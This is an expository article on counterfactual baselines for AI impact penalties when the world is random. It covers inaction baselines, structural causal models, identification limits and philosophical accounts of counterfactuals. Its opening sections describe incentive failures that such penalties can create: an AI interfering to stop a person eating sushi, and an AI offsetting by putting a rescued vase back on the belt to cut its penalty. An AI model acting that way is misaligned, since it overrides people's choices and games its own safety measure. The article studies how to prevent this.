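# Counterfactual baselines for AI impact when the world is stochastic

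## What is an impact baseline, and what changes when the world is random?

An impact measure is a number that represents how much an AI system's actions have changed the world. Designers usually subtract it from the system's reward as a penalty. This helps because nobody can list everything a machine ought to leave alone. Someone who tells a robot to carry a box across a room will remember to reward the delivery, but may well forget to mention a vase in the way. If the robot also lost reward for every change it made to the room, it would have a reason to walk round the vase even if the designer never thought of it.

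An impact baseline is the state of the world, or the spread of possible states, that the designer compares with the AI's actual results to measure its impact. Most proposals use what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. In a world without chance, this is a single state that a good enough model can predict. When weather, dice or other people affect what happens, many outcomes may have been possible without the AI's action, and it becomes hard to say which of them the AI should be held responsible for.

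### The penalty and its three usual baselines

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the AI's goal as *U* = *u* − *μR*. Here *u* is the score for the task, *R* is the penalty for impact and *μ* is a weight. They put a ceiling on *u* and none on *R*, so that no amount of success at the task could pay for unlimited damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, carried the idea into reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. At each step *t* their AI receives

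*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *β* · *d*(*s*ₜ₊₁; *s*′ₜ₊₁)

The first term is the task reward for taking action *a*ₜ in state *s*ₜ. In the second term, *s*ₜ₊₁ is the state that follows, *s*′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state, and *d* is the deviation measure, which computes a penalty from the two states. The weight *β* should be low enough that an AI making omelettes still breaks eggs, but high enough that an AI crossing a room goes around the vase rather than through it. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the default method is to start with a weight so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI begins to work.

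Penalties of this kind are still in use. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the penalty's fixed weight with one that adjusts as the system runs. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes a trial in which language-model agents grant each other favours, some of which harm an absent team. Penalising the harm cut its rate among these trap favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also became slightly less helpful, granting 70.5% of favours, down from 77.5%. The experimenters could penalise harm directly because they knew what it looked like, whereas a general impact measure relies only on comparison with a baseline.

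The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the AI began. An AI with this baseline loses reward for changes that people make, so it has an incentive to prevent those changes, a problem called *interference*. In a toy sushi restaurant built by Krakovna and colleagues, a person at the end of a conveyor belt is about to eat a dish, and the AI has a reason to take the dish away.

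The inaction baseline, which is what would have happened if the AI had done nothing since the start, removes that reason because the person eats the sushi in that world too. Its flaw is that it encourages *offsetting*, where the AI does its job and then undoes it. Suppose the AI earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls from the end and breaks. The vase breaks in the inaction world, so after collecting the reward, the AI can shrink its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

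*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) addresses this problem with the stepwise inaction baseline, which is what would have happened if the AI had done nothing at its latest step only. Once the vase is off the belt, the baseline also has it off the belt, so the AI gains nothing by returning it.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, returned to the older inaction baseline because the stepwise baseline can remove an AI's reason to undo its own actions. In their example, an AI opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Under the stepwise baseline, the open door is already part of the default one step later, so the AI has no reason to close it. If the comparison is instead with the world in which the AI never left the house, it still has a reason to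 close the door. Other papers have kept the stepwise baseline, including *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), partly because it guarantees that an AI that does nothing receives no penalty.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) summarises the side-effects literature as using the baseline as a reference point for measuring impact, not as a standard for judging how well the AI performs. The baseline is not always safe, either. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that doing nothing probably means a crash for a car already moving along a motorway. Krakovna conceded in the AXRP interview that "doing nothing" is clear only in toy environments that supply an explicit do-nothing action.

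Both inaction baselines require a model, and this matters more here than their differences. We can observe the starting state directly, but once the AI has acted, we can't observe what would have happened if it had done nothing, so we have to use a model to estimate it.

### When doing nothing has more than one outcome

Most of this work describes the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The AI's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions.

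If every transition probability is 0 or 1, the process is deterministic, and running the do-nothing policy forward from the start yields one baseline state. Otherwise, different runs yield different states. The baseline state is then a random variable, as Naiff and Goel (2023) note in their review of the field in *Low-impact agency*.

The standard formulas are unclear about whether a baseline is a single state or a distribution over states. Lindner and colleagues introduce the baseline as a function that returns a state, which the deviation measure compares with the actual one. Later in the same paper, they write the inaction baseline as a distribution over states. Either definition is reasonable, but a formula for the distance between two states doesn't define the distance between a state and a distribution. The original proposal didn't have this gap, which appeared when later authors moved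 from distributions to states. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline was a probability distribution over worlds, given that the AI never came on. They imagined the start signal crossing an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it, so that "the AI never came on" would be an event with a probability of its own.

The clearest statement of the resulting problem is the two-paragraph Appendix C of Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper. The body of the paper defines an interference incentive as present when some policy scores better than the baseline policy on the auxiliary reward alone, which is the reward that discourages side effects. The AI then has a reason to meddle even when it has no task. Krakovna and colleagues prove that their method creates no such incentive in deterministic environments, and the appendix covers stochastic ones.

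It describes an AI in a room, with a baseline policy of staying where it is. A person walks in, and 10% of the time that person knocks over a vase. (A few lines later, the 10% becomes the chance that the person walks in at all, but this doesn't affect the argument.) According to the paper, the AI should not interfere in the 10% of cases where the person was going to break the vase, and should not break the vase itself in the other 90%. An average over the possibilities cannot meet both requirements, because it gives the same reference point in every case, something like a vase that is one-tenth broken. The paper therefore concludes that the right comparison is with a specific counterfactual, in which this person either was or was not going to knock over the vase on this occasion.

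The paper makes this precise with the *random seed*, the number from which a program generates all its pseudo-random draws. Two runs with the same seed get the same luck. Under the refined definition, there is an interference incentive whenever the baseline policy is not optimal conditional on the seed. The AI's actual result is therefore compared with the result of inaction under the same luck, and the penalty depends on the seed. The paper says it is unclear how to do this outside a simulated environment. A year later, in the AXRP interview, Krakovna gave the same example with sushi instead of the vase, called the seed idea "not very satisfying", and said the stochastic case was an open question.

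The argument depends on an easily missed premise, that what matters is who broke this vase on this occasion. A reader who cares only about how often vases break may see no need for a specific counterfactual. But anyone who shares the intuition behind the premise will find the step from averages to single cases hard to reject.

A simplified version of the example, the vase room, contains one vase that is either intact or broken at the end of the run. If the AI does nothing, the vase breaks with probability 0.10. The AI can do its task by following the *equal-risk policy*, under which the vase also breaks with probability 0.10, or the *higher-risk policy*, under which it breaks with probability 0.30. These probabilities don't specify how the vase breaks or on which occasions.

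An AI that does nothing can still be penalized if the designer handles the baseline carelessly. Let the deviation be 1 when the vase's actual condition differs from its condition in the baseline, and 0 when they match. Suppose the AI does nothing, and the designer gets a baseline state by simulating inaction again with a new random seed. The vase breaks in exactly one of the two runs with probability 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.18, so the AI's average penalty is 0.18. A footnote to the blog post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* makes the general point that outside deterministic settings, the penalty mixes the AI's impact with the environment's own randomness. If both runs use the same seed, the idle AI's penalty is zero, as it should be.

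### Making the luck explicit

Outside a simulator there is no seed to read off, and a Markov decision process has nothing that could play its part. It supports predictions about future states. It does not determine what would have happened in a past run under another action, as Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, explain. For that one needs a structural causal model, a set of equations that computes each variable from its causes and from random inputs. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, write the equation for the next state as

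*S*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*S*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *U*ₜ)

The exogenous noise *U*ₜ contains all the randomness in the step, so *f* returns a single next state for any given state, action and noise. Any Markov decision process can be rewritten this way without changing its transition probabilities.

For the vase room, let *U* be a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. In the *matched model*, the vase breaks when *U* is below 0.10, both under inaction and under the equal-risk policy. For example, a clumsy visitor might break the vase on the same days whether or not the AI is at work.

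Now the AI follows the equal-risk policy and the vase breaks. We can work out whether it would have broken had the AI done nothing in three steps, which the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) treats as the definition of a counterfactual in such a model. The first step, *abduction*, is to infer the noise from what happened. The vase broke, so *U* was below 0.10. The second step, *action*, is to replace the equal-risk policy with inaction in the equations and leave everything else unchanged. The third step, *prediction*, is to recompute the outcome with the inferred noise. Because *U* is below 0.10, the vase also breaks under inaction, so the AI made no difference in the matched model.

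An interventional prediction skips the first step, which is to infer the noise. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) shows that without this step, the same procedure returns the probabilities of outcomes when someone imposes an action. In the vase room, it draws *U* afresh from the whole range and gives a 0.10 probability that the vase breaks. An experimenter could check that figure by leaving the AI idle in a thousand such rooms and counting the broken vases. Unlike the counterfactual distribution, which describes this room on the occasion when the vase broke, the interventional distribution describes rooms of this kind in general.

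Another set of equations, the *swapped model*, gives the same 10% chance of a broken vase under both inaction and the equal-risk policy. It keeps the rule for inaction, but the equal-risk policy now breaks the vase when *U* is 0.90 or more. For example, the AI might stand between the visitor and the vase on the days the visitor is clumsy, and knock the vase over with its elbow on some of the other days. If the vase breaks while the AI is at work, abduction puts *U* at 0.90 or above. The vase would have survived under inaction at those values, so the AI caused the break.

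Suppose instead that the vase survives under the equal-risk policy. In the matched model, *U* was 0.10 or more, so the vase would certainly have survived inaction too. In the swapped model, *U* was below 0.90. The vase would have broken under inaction if *U* was below 0.10, so the chance that the AI saved it is 0.10 / 0.90, or about 11%. An observation often narrows the range of possible noise values without determining the exact value, so the counterfactual outcome can stay random even though the equations are deterministic. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) makes this point about Markov decision processes in general.

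### Couplings and identification

The matched and swapped models differ in their *coupling*. A coupling is a joint distribution over the actual outcome and the baseline outcome that preserves the separate distribution of each. A structural causal model produces one automatically because it uses the same noise for both courses of action. The table shows three couplings of inaction with the equal-risk policy. In the independent coupling, a separate random draw determines each outcome.

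| Coupling | Breaks either way | Breaks only under the policy | Breaks only under inaction | Survives either way | If it broke under the policy, chance it would have broken anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 100% |
| Independent | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 10% |
| Swapped | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0% |

In every row, the first two probabilities add up to 0.10, the breakage rate under the policy, and the first and third add up to 0.10, the rate under inaction. The rows differ in everything else. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) makes the same division. It takes the interventional distributions as given and lets the modeller choose the coupling between them, within the limits those distributions impose.

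A quantity is *identified* when every model that satisfies the stated assumptions and fits the available data gives the same value for it. Repeated trials of inaction identify the 0.10 but not the last column of the table. Trials of the equal-risk policy do not help, because all three couplings predict the same results for those too. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe this problem for Markov decision processes with discrete states, where several choices of noise and equations can reproduce the transition probabilities but give different counterfactuals. They get a unique answer by adding the assumption that the causal model belongs to a particular family.

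Better prediction does not solve this problem. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that no criterion can identify what would have followed a different action under the same random shock if it depends only on the distributions of outcomes that actually follow each action. Such criteria include a model's fit to data and the calibration of its probabilities. The paper gives the example of a round, bell-shaped cloud of points in the plane. Rotating the cloud by an angle that depends on the action leaves its distribution unchanged, so no test on outcomes can detect the rotation. But the rotation gives each point a different counterpart under the other action.

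### Three separate questions about a baseline

Someone who says that the baseline is unknown may mean any of three things, and each would need a different remedy.

One possible problem is that the baseline is not *well defined*, meaning that the words "what would have happened" do not refer to anything. This can happen because nobody has specified what inaction would consist of, which is a risk wherever the environment has no explicit do-nothing action. It can also happen because of chance. A structural causal model contains *U* by construction, so the three-step procedure always returns an outcome or a distribution within the model. But writing down equations does not establish whether a real room contains anything that corresponds to *U*, some fact settled independently of what the AI does.

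Another possibility is that the baseline is well defined but not *identified*. There may be a fact about whether this vase would have survived, but the available data and assumptions are compatible with both answers. Lally and colleagues call this causal uncertainty. Resolving it requires a different kind of evidence or a further assumption, and the assumption would need its own defence.

The third is that the baseline still has to be *estimated* well. Lally and colleagues call this statistical uncertainty and illustrate it with a learned model of sepsis treatment. Under the best estimate of the transition probabilities, a different dose would have prevented a bad outcome. Under other estimates supported by the same patient records, the patient would have fared badly at either dose. Estimation can be difficult even for quantities that the data determine. *Nonparametric Identification and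 Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding* (2026) treats a setting in which the separate outcome distributions are identified but the joint distribution has only upper and lower bounds. The formulas for those bounds have sharp corners, so the usual statistical methods do not work.

More data solves only the last of these problems. If the vase breaks in 100 of 1,000 idle runs, the 95% confidence interval for the breakage rate under inaction is about 0.08 to 0.12. A million runs would narrow that interval to almost nothing, but all three rows of the table would still be consistent with the data.

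## Why can't experiments show what would have happened?

An experimenter can run the vase room as often as they like, but in each run the AI either stays idle or follows the equal-risk policy, and the vase ends up intact or broken. A counterfactual question is about the outcomes of both courses of action on the same occasion, and each run shows only one of them. Two small tables are enough to prove that averaging over more runs doesn't solve this problem.

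### Two models that fit every experiment

Shpitser and Pearl (2007), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, state the method of proof as a lemma. To prove that some data do not determine a quantity, it is enough to find two causal models that agree on all the data and disagree on the quantity. The matched and swapped models of the vase room are such a pair. In the matched model, the vase breaks in the same runs with and without the AI:

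| Matched model | Breaks if the AI is idle | Survives if the AI is idle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks under the equal-risk policy | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Survives under the equal-risk policy | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 |

In the swapped model, it never breaks in the same runs:

| Swapped model | Breaks if the AI is idle | Survives if the AI is idle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
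| Breaks under the equal-risk policy | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Survives under the equal-risk policy | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 |

Trials of the equal-risk policy estimate the totals in the right-hand column, and trials of inaction estimate the totals in the bottom row. These totals are the same in both tables, so experimenters will find a 10% breakage rate under either course of action, whichever model is true. The tables differ only in their four inner cells. Each inner cell gives the probability of a pair of outcomes, one with the AI acting and one with it idle, but each run shows only one of the two.

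Suppose the vase breaks while the AI is at work, and its owner asks whether it would have survived without the AI. Because the vase broke, this run belongs in the top row, where the answer is certainly no under the matched model and certainly yes under the swapped model.

More runs can't distinguish the two models, because both assign the same probability to any record of runs. This holds for any mix of idle and active runs, even if the experimenter changes the plan as results come in. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts out thinking the models equally likely will still think so after a million runs. Describing a table with four cells that add up to 1 takes three numbers, but experiments supply only two of them, the breakage rate under each course of action. The third, the chance that the vase breaks either way, could be anything from 0 to 0.10.

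Under the higher-risk policy, the owner still can't tell whether the AI made a difference in this run. The 30% breakage rate proves only that the AI makes a difference in some runs, since the rate would otherwise match the 10% under inaction.

*Counterfactual World Models* measures how much this gap limits prediction when damage comes in degrees. Suppose the damage is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under both actions. In one model, a run with damage *u* under the first action would also have had damage *u* under the second, while in the other model it would have had damage 1 − *u*. Someone who knows both distributions, but not which model is true, sees the damage under the first action and has to guess the damage under the second. The lowest mean squared error they can guarantee is 1/12, which they get by guessing 1/2 every time. This equals the variance of the damage, so they could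 guarantee the same error without seeing the outcome.

Running the same room with the AI on Monday and without it on Tuesday helps only if the cause of Monday's result, such as a wobbly shelf, is still there on Tuesday. If the cause was a visitor's stumble, Tuesday's run doesn't show what would have happened on Monday without the AI. *Counterfactual World Models* therefore limits its impossibility result to data in which every run has a fresh disturbance.

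The proof also holds whether or not there is a fact about what would have happened to this particular vase. It shows only that, if there is one, experiments of this kind would not reveal it.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

The causal hierarchy theorem shows that the vase room is a typical example. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved the theorem in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. It concerns three layers of causal questions that the computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged as a ladder. Seeing covers the distributions that a passive observer records, doing covers interventional distributions, and imagining covers counterfactual ones.

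A medical example in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) illustrates the gaps between the layers. Physicians choose between two treatments. With one setting of the example's free parameter, 37.5% of the patients who get treatment 1 recover, and none of those who get treatment 0 do. But the physicians give treatment 0 to their oldest patients, who would not recover on either treatment. If an experimenter assigns the treatments regardless of age, 40% recover on treatment 0 and 30% on treatment 1, which reverses the ranking.

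Experiments of this kind go beyond observation by showing what happens when the investigator assigns a treatment, but they don't show what would have happened to the same patients on a different one. In the example's equations, a patient who recovered on treatment 1 would also have recovered on treatment 0. Other equations give the same records and the same experimental rates, but in those equations a patient who recovered on treatment 1 would not have recovered on treatment 0.

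For a given causal model, a higher layer *collapses* to a lower one if every model that matches the given model on the lower layer also matches it on the higher layer. Full knowledge of the lower layer would then determine the higher one. The theorem is that collapse almost never happens. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) restates this as the claim that the models in which a collapse occurs have Lebesgue measure zero, under a suitable encoding that treats models with the same counterfactuals as one.

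Lebesgue measure extends length, area and volume to any number of dimensions. A line drawn on a sheet of paper has zero area, so a dart thrown at random has probability zero of landing exactly on it. In the vase room, the possible pairs of breakage rates form a square, with the rate under inaction along one side and the rate under the AI's policy along the other. The two rates determine the whole joint table only if at least one of them is exactly 0 or 1. Otherwise, one number in the table remains free. If the vase never breaks when the AI is idle, for instance, then it would have survived inaction every time it broke under the AI's policy. Such cases make up the edge of the square, which has zero area.

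"Almost always" therefore refers to the space of possible models, and the actual world is not a random draw from that space. A vase in a locked cabinet may have a breakage rate of zero. An engineer with good reason to think a system is an exception can rely on that reason despite the theorem.

Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, proved a version of the result that doesn't depend on a choice of measure. They showed that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a *meager* set of models. A meager set is small in a topological sense, meaning that it is a countable union of sets, none of which is dense in any region of the space. A set can be meager without having measure zero, and vice versa, so it matters that exceptions to the hierarchy are rare in both senses.

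The theorem applies to someone who has only data from the lower layers. The missing knowledge could come from physics, source code or an assumption that someone is willing to defend. It need not be a complete set of equations, because certain properties of the equations can be enough to compute a counterfactual, according to the short note *3 layer causal hierarchy*.

Experiments may still determine many counterfactuals despite the theorem, because collapse fails if even one quantity in the higher layer is undetermined. The theorem also doesn't measure how far apart the rival answers are. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (Maringgele and Etesami, 2026) gives an example in which the query is the probability that an outcome would occur with a treatment but not without it. Passive records leave a range 0.6 wide. Experiments on both treatment and non-treatment are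 certain to narrow that range, but in the worst case it is still 0.4 wide.

### The counterfactuals that experiments can reach

Shpitser and Pearl worked out exactly which counterfactual probabilities can be calculated from experimental results. They assume that the investigator has the results of every possible experiment and a *causal diagram*, which has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects and a two-headed arrow between any two variables that share a hidden cause. Their algorithm draws a copy of the diagram for each hypothetical world in the question and connects the copies through the same hidden causes. It merges any variables that must be equal across worlds, then splits the question, where possible, into parts that single experiments could measure. They prove that the algorithm is complete, meaning that whenever it fails, there are two models that give the same results for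 every experiment but different answers to the question.

Experiments can't answer a counterfactual question when a group of variables shares hidden causes and the question requires one of their direct causes to have two different values at once. The vase question is the simplest case. The AI's action directly affects the vase, the same luck operates in both worlds, and the AI works in one world but is idle in the other. Shpitser and Pearl's result covers every diagram in which the action is a direct cause of the outcome, so a more detailed diagram of the room would not make the question answerable as long as the action remained a direct cause.

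Other counterfactuals are within reach, including the effect of a two-valued treatment on people who did not receive it. Suppose staff decide each morning whether to run the AI, and they run it on half of all days. In an experiment that keeps the AI idle whatever the staff want, the vase breaks on 10% of days. On the days when staff themselves chose to leave the AI idle, it broke only 4% of the time. The 10% is an average over both kinds of day, so on the days when staff chose to run the AI, an idle AI would have meant a breakage rate of 16%:

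0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.10

This is a genuine counterfactual about days that actually went another way. But it averages over all the days when the staff made a particular choice, without separating those when the vase broke from those when it survived. The subtraction also works only because there are two options. With a third option, the equation would have two unknowns, and Shpitser and Pearl show that the answer then depends on the structure of the diagram.

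In linear models, every counterfactual is testable because the outcome is a fixed multiple of the action plus noise. The investigator can subtract the action's effect to find the noise, then add the effect of a different action. A binary outcome, such as whether a vase breaks, doesn't fit this model. Later work has widened the set of cases that algorithms for identifying counterfactuals from experiments can handle. *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (2021) doesn't require every experiment to be available. It also covers questions with one hypothetical inside another, such as what would have happened if the AI had moved but the visitor had behaved as though it had stayed still.

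All these results concern calculating a counterfactual from other data. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) asked when an experimenter could sample one directly. They call a distribution *realizable* if some physical procedure can draw samples from it, given that nobody can go back in time and treat the same case differently. Park and Lee build on this idea and warn that experimenters may be unable to sample a counterfactual even when it is mathematically well defined.

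The 16% figure is realizable, meaning an experiment can sample its distribution directly. Each morning, staff write down whether they intend to run the AI, and a coin toss then decides whether it runs. The samples are the days when staff meant to run the AI but the coin toss left it idle. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) treats this kind of *counterfactual randomization* as a way for an AI to learn from its own intended actions. Unlike the subtraction, this method also works with three or more options, but it requires the written intention to match what the staff would have done without the coin toss.

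In some systems, an experimenter can also give different parts of the system different versions of the same input. For example, they could tell the visitor that the AI is off while it is running, to learn how much of its effect comes from visitors' reactions to it.

No experiment can observe what happens to the same vase on the same occasion both with the AI working and with it idle. A coin flip can determine which of the two happens, but the experimenter then sees whether the vase breaks only in that case. To observe both outcomes, the experimenter would have to go back in time and try the other option.

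### Learned world models have the same gap

A *world model* is a learned system that predicts what will follow each action. *Counterfactual World Models* proved in November 2026 that such a system cannot learn the missing coupling from observed transitions, however many it is trained on.

The proof starts with a model that produces the outcome of action *a* by passing random noise *u* through a function *T*ₐ. If the function is invertible, the counterfactual for another action *b* seems easy to compute. Recover the noise from the observed outcome *y*, then pass it through the function for *b*:

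*T*_b(*T*ₐ⁻¹(*y*))

Now insert an extra step for each action, a relabelling *G*ₐ that moves individual noise values around but leaves their overall distribution unchanged. The noise entering *T*ₐ has the same distribution as before, and so do the outcomes. The counterfactual, however, becomes

*T*_b(*G*_b(*G*ₐ⁻¹(*T*ₐ⁻¹(*y*))))

If the relabelling is the same for both actions, the two middle steps cancel. If it depends on the action, they generally don't.

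For example, suppose the noise is a point in the plane whose two coordinates are independent draws from the same Gaussian distribution, centred on zero. In the first model, the outcome is that point under either action. In the alternative model, the outcome is the same point under action 0, but under action 1 the point is rotated 90 degrees counterclockwise about the origin. Rotation doesn't change the distribution of the points, so both models predict the same distribution of outcomes for each action. Now suppose the AI takes action 0 and an object lands two metres east of the origin. Under action 1, it would have landed in the same place according to the first model, but two metres north of the origin according to the alternative.

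The two models therefore get the same score on any measure based on their predicted distributions, so even a perfect score can't show that a model's counterfactual is correct. Conversely, the paper proves that any other invertible model that fits the same distributions differs from the original by some relabelling of this kind.

*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026), a paper on robot manipulation, gives a shorter proof using two models. In the first model, both actions produce the outcome *U*. In the second, the first action produces *U* and the second produces −*U*. The average effect of switching actions is zero in both models. But if larger values are better, switching never does harm in the first model and does harm half the time in the second. The data can't determine the probability of harm, which sounds like the figure a safety engineer would want.

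Yang and colleagues use that probability to veto risky changes of plan, so they need the coupling. To get it, they assume a structure for how actions affect objects and add a consistency check during training. The system predicts the outcome of another action, infers the noise from that prediction, and must then recover the outcome that actually occurred. But both models in their proof pass this check perfectly, so it can't distinguish between them.

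Whether the gap matters depends on what the counterfactual is used for. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, train AIs by comparing actual rewards with counterfactual ones, so that lucky outcomes aren't mistaken for good decisions. They prove that a learned model can give exact counterfactuals even when it is wrong about the distribution of the noise. "Exact" here means exact for one of the causal models that fit the environment, and they acknowledge that there may be several. Any of these models will do for their purpose, because the choice doesn't bias the direction in which training pushes the AI.

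An impact penalty lacks this protection. If the penalty is 1 whenever the vase's condition differs from what it would have been under inaction, the equal-risk policy has an average penalty of 0 in the matched model and 0.20 in the swapped model.

### When the question disappears

A deterministic world has no noise to relabel, so a designer who knows the rules and the starting state can compute the baseline. *Counterfactual World Models* makes the same exception for noise that can take only one value. But the designer must know the starting state. A coin toss may follow fixed laws of motion, but to anyone who can't measure the flick of the thumb, the flick acts as noise.

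When the noise is fully observed and enters through a known mechanism, the investigator can also compute what would have happened by putting the recorded noise and the other action into the equation. Knowing the mechanism without observing the noise may give only a probability, such as the 11% chance in the swapped model that the AI saved a vase that survived.

In physical systems, partial knowledge of the mechanism can make counterfactual estimates much more accurate. *Counterfactual World Models* considers cases in which the action and the disturbance act separately, like a boat's engine and the current. Over a short step, the drift observed on one heading is then almost the same as it would have been on another. On four simulated tasks, using this assumption raised the share of variance explained in the true counterfactual outcomes from 38–46% to 86–96%. The researchers could check the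 answers because a simulator can repeat the same disturbance. Ordinary data can't confirm the assumption, which fails for a worn motor whose error grows with the size of the command.

If the noise is observable but the mechanism is unknown, experiments become useful again. Suppose a camera in the vase room rates each visitor's steadiness from 0 to 1, and this rating is the noise *U* in both models. In trials of the equal-risk policy, breaks would happen only at ratings below 0.10 under the matched model and only at 0.90 or above under the swapped model. A single break would show which model is wrong.

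However, the record has to be complete. Kim and colleagues divide noise into a visible part, which an observer can work out from what happened, and a hidden part. Suppose clumsy visitors come on 20% of days, and the vase breaks on half of those days and no others, with or without the AI. If the camera shows only whether a visitor is clumsy, it can't show which of the clumsy days would end in a break. The breaks with the AI and the breaks without it could therefore again fall on the same days or on opposite ones.

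## Is there a fact about what would have happened if chance is real?

The matched and swapped models of the vase room fit the same experiments, but one of them might still be true. Whether it makes sense to say so depends partly on where the 10% breakage rate comes from. The rate may reflect our ignorance of details, such as a visitor's loose shoelace or bad night's sleep, that would let us predict exactly which days the vase breaks. Or it may reflect *objective chance*, a probability that remains even for someone who knows the complete present state of the world and all its laws. To add objective chance to the vase room, suppose a quantum random-number generator makes one draw when the door opens, and with probability 0.10 a motor then knocks the vase off its shelf.

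The question "would the vase have broken if the AI had done nothing?" has an unknown answer if the 10% only reflects ignorance, but it may have no answer if the 10% is an objective chance. Hájek, in *Most Counterfactuals are False*, quotes two stories by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker that illustrate the difference. In the first, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a coin, and a thief runs off with it before they see how it landed. One believes it landed heads and the other tails, so one of them is right. In the second, the thief takes the coin before the toss, and the two argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker judges that neither is right unless some further fact makes one of the claims true.

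Once an AI has acted, asking what would have happened if it hadn't is like asking how an untossed coin would have landed. In most real rooms, though, the uncertainty probably comes more from ignorance than from chance. Hájek argues that quantum mechanics makes even billiard balls indeterministic, but the chances in such examples, like one ball tunnelling through another, are minute. A 10% probability that a visitor will knock over a vase must come largely from things we don't know about the visitor.

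### Stalnaker and Lewis

*Conditional excluded middle* is the principle that, for any supposition and any outcome, either the outcome would have happened or it would not have. Todd, Rabern and Schwarz say in *Illusions of Commutativity* that this seems to imply there is a fact about whether a coin that nobody flips would have landed heads or tails. The linguistic evidence they examine for the principle is that people seem to treat "it's not true that the vase would have broken" as equivalent to "the vase would not have broken".

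The principle is easiest to understand through the theory of counterfactuals that most philosophers accept in outline, on which a counterfactual is true if its outcome occurs in the most similar possible worlds where the supposition holds (Hájek, *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*). Stalnaker's version picks out one such world. When several are equally similar, he treats the choice as indeterminate and counts a statement as true only if it is true whichever world we pick. "The vase would have broken or it would have survived" passes that test, but neither half passes by itself. For the quantum draw, Stalnaker's theory therefore gives a single baseline state, broken or intact, but nothing settles which, so a designer can't put it into a formula for the distance between two states.

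David Lewis rejected the principle. His best-known example concerns the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian? *What If Bizet and Verdi had Been Compatriots?* explains that this is hard to answer because a world where both are Italian seems exactly as close to ours as one where both are French. Lewis held that "Bizet would have been Italian" and "Bizet would not have been Italian" are both false. *Talking about worlds* points out that he conceded this sounds like a contradiction. Williamson (1988), in *Bivalence and subjunctive conditionals*, took Lewis's side by separating the denial of a whole conditional from the denial of its outcome. Someone who denies that a vase would have broken if dropped may still think that it might have.

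In the vase room, if the vase breaks in some of the closest worlds where the AI does nothing and survives in others, Lewis's approach makes "it would have broken" and "it would have survived" both false. The baseline is then a set of two states with no weights. The designer can turn this set into a distribution by weighting each state by its chance, since it is true that the vase would have had a 10% chance of breaking if the AI had done nothing.

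### Hájek's argument from chance

Hájek's slogan is "chanciness undermines wouldiness". He goes further than Stalnaker and says that Tweedledee and Tweedledum are both wrong about the untossed coin. He argues that nothing determines how a chance process would have turned out, because otherwise it wouldn't be a chance process. The argument applies however small the chance of the other outcome. Hájek thinks it is strictly false that you would come down if you jumped, because there is a tiny chance that you wouldn't. On his view, most ordinary counterfactuals are false, although they can still be reasonable to say.

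A 90% chance of surviving inaction doesn't make it true that a vase would have survived. Hájek argues this with a heavily biased coin tossed 100 million times, but thirty separate rooms with one vase each are enough here. If a 90% chance were sufficient, each of the thirty vases would have survived, so all thirty would have survived. But the chance that at least one would have broken is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, which also clears the 90% threshold. The rule therefore implies both that every vase would have survived and that at least one would not. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because someone can always add more rooms. A designer makes the same mistake by using the most likely outcome as the baseline. That baseline has no broken vases, although an average of three would have broken under inaction.

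On Hájek's view, there is no single baseline state when the outcome is chancy, but there can be a probability distribution over possible states. For example, "If the AI had been idle, the vase would have had a 10% chance of breaking" can be true.

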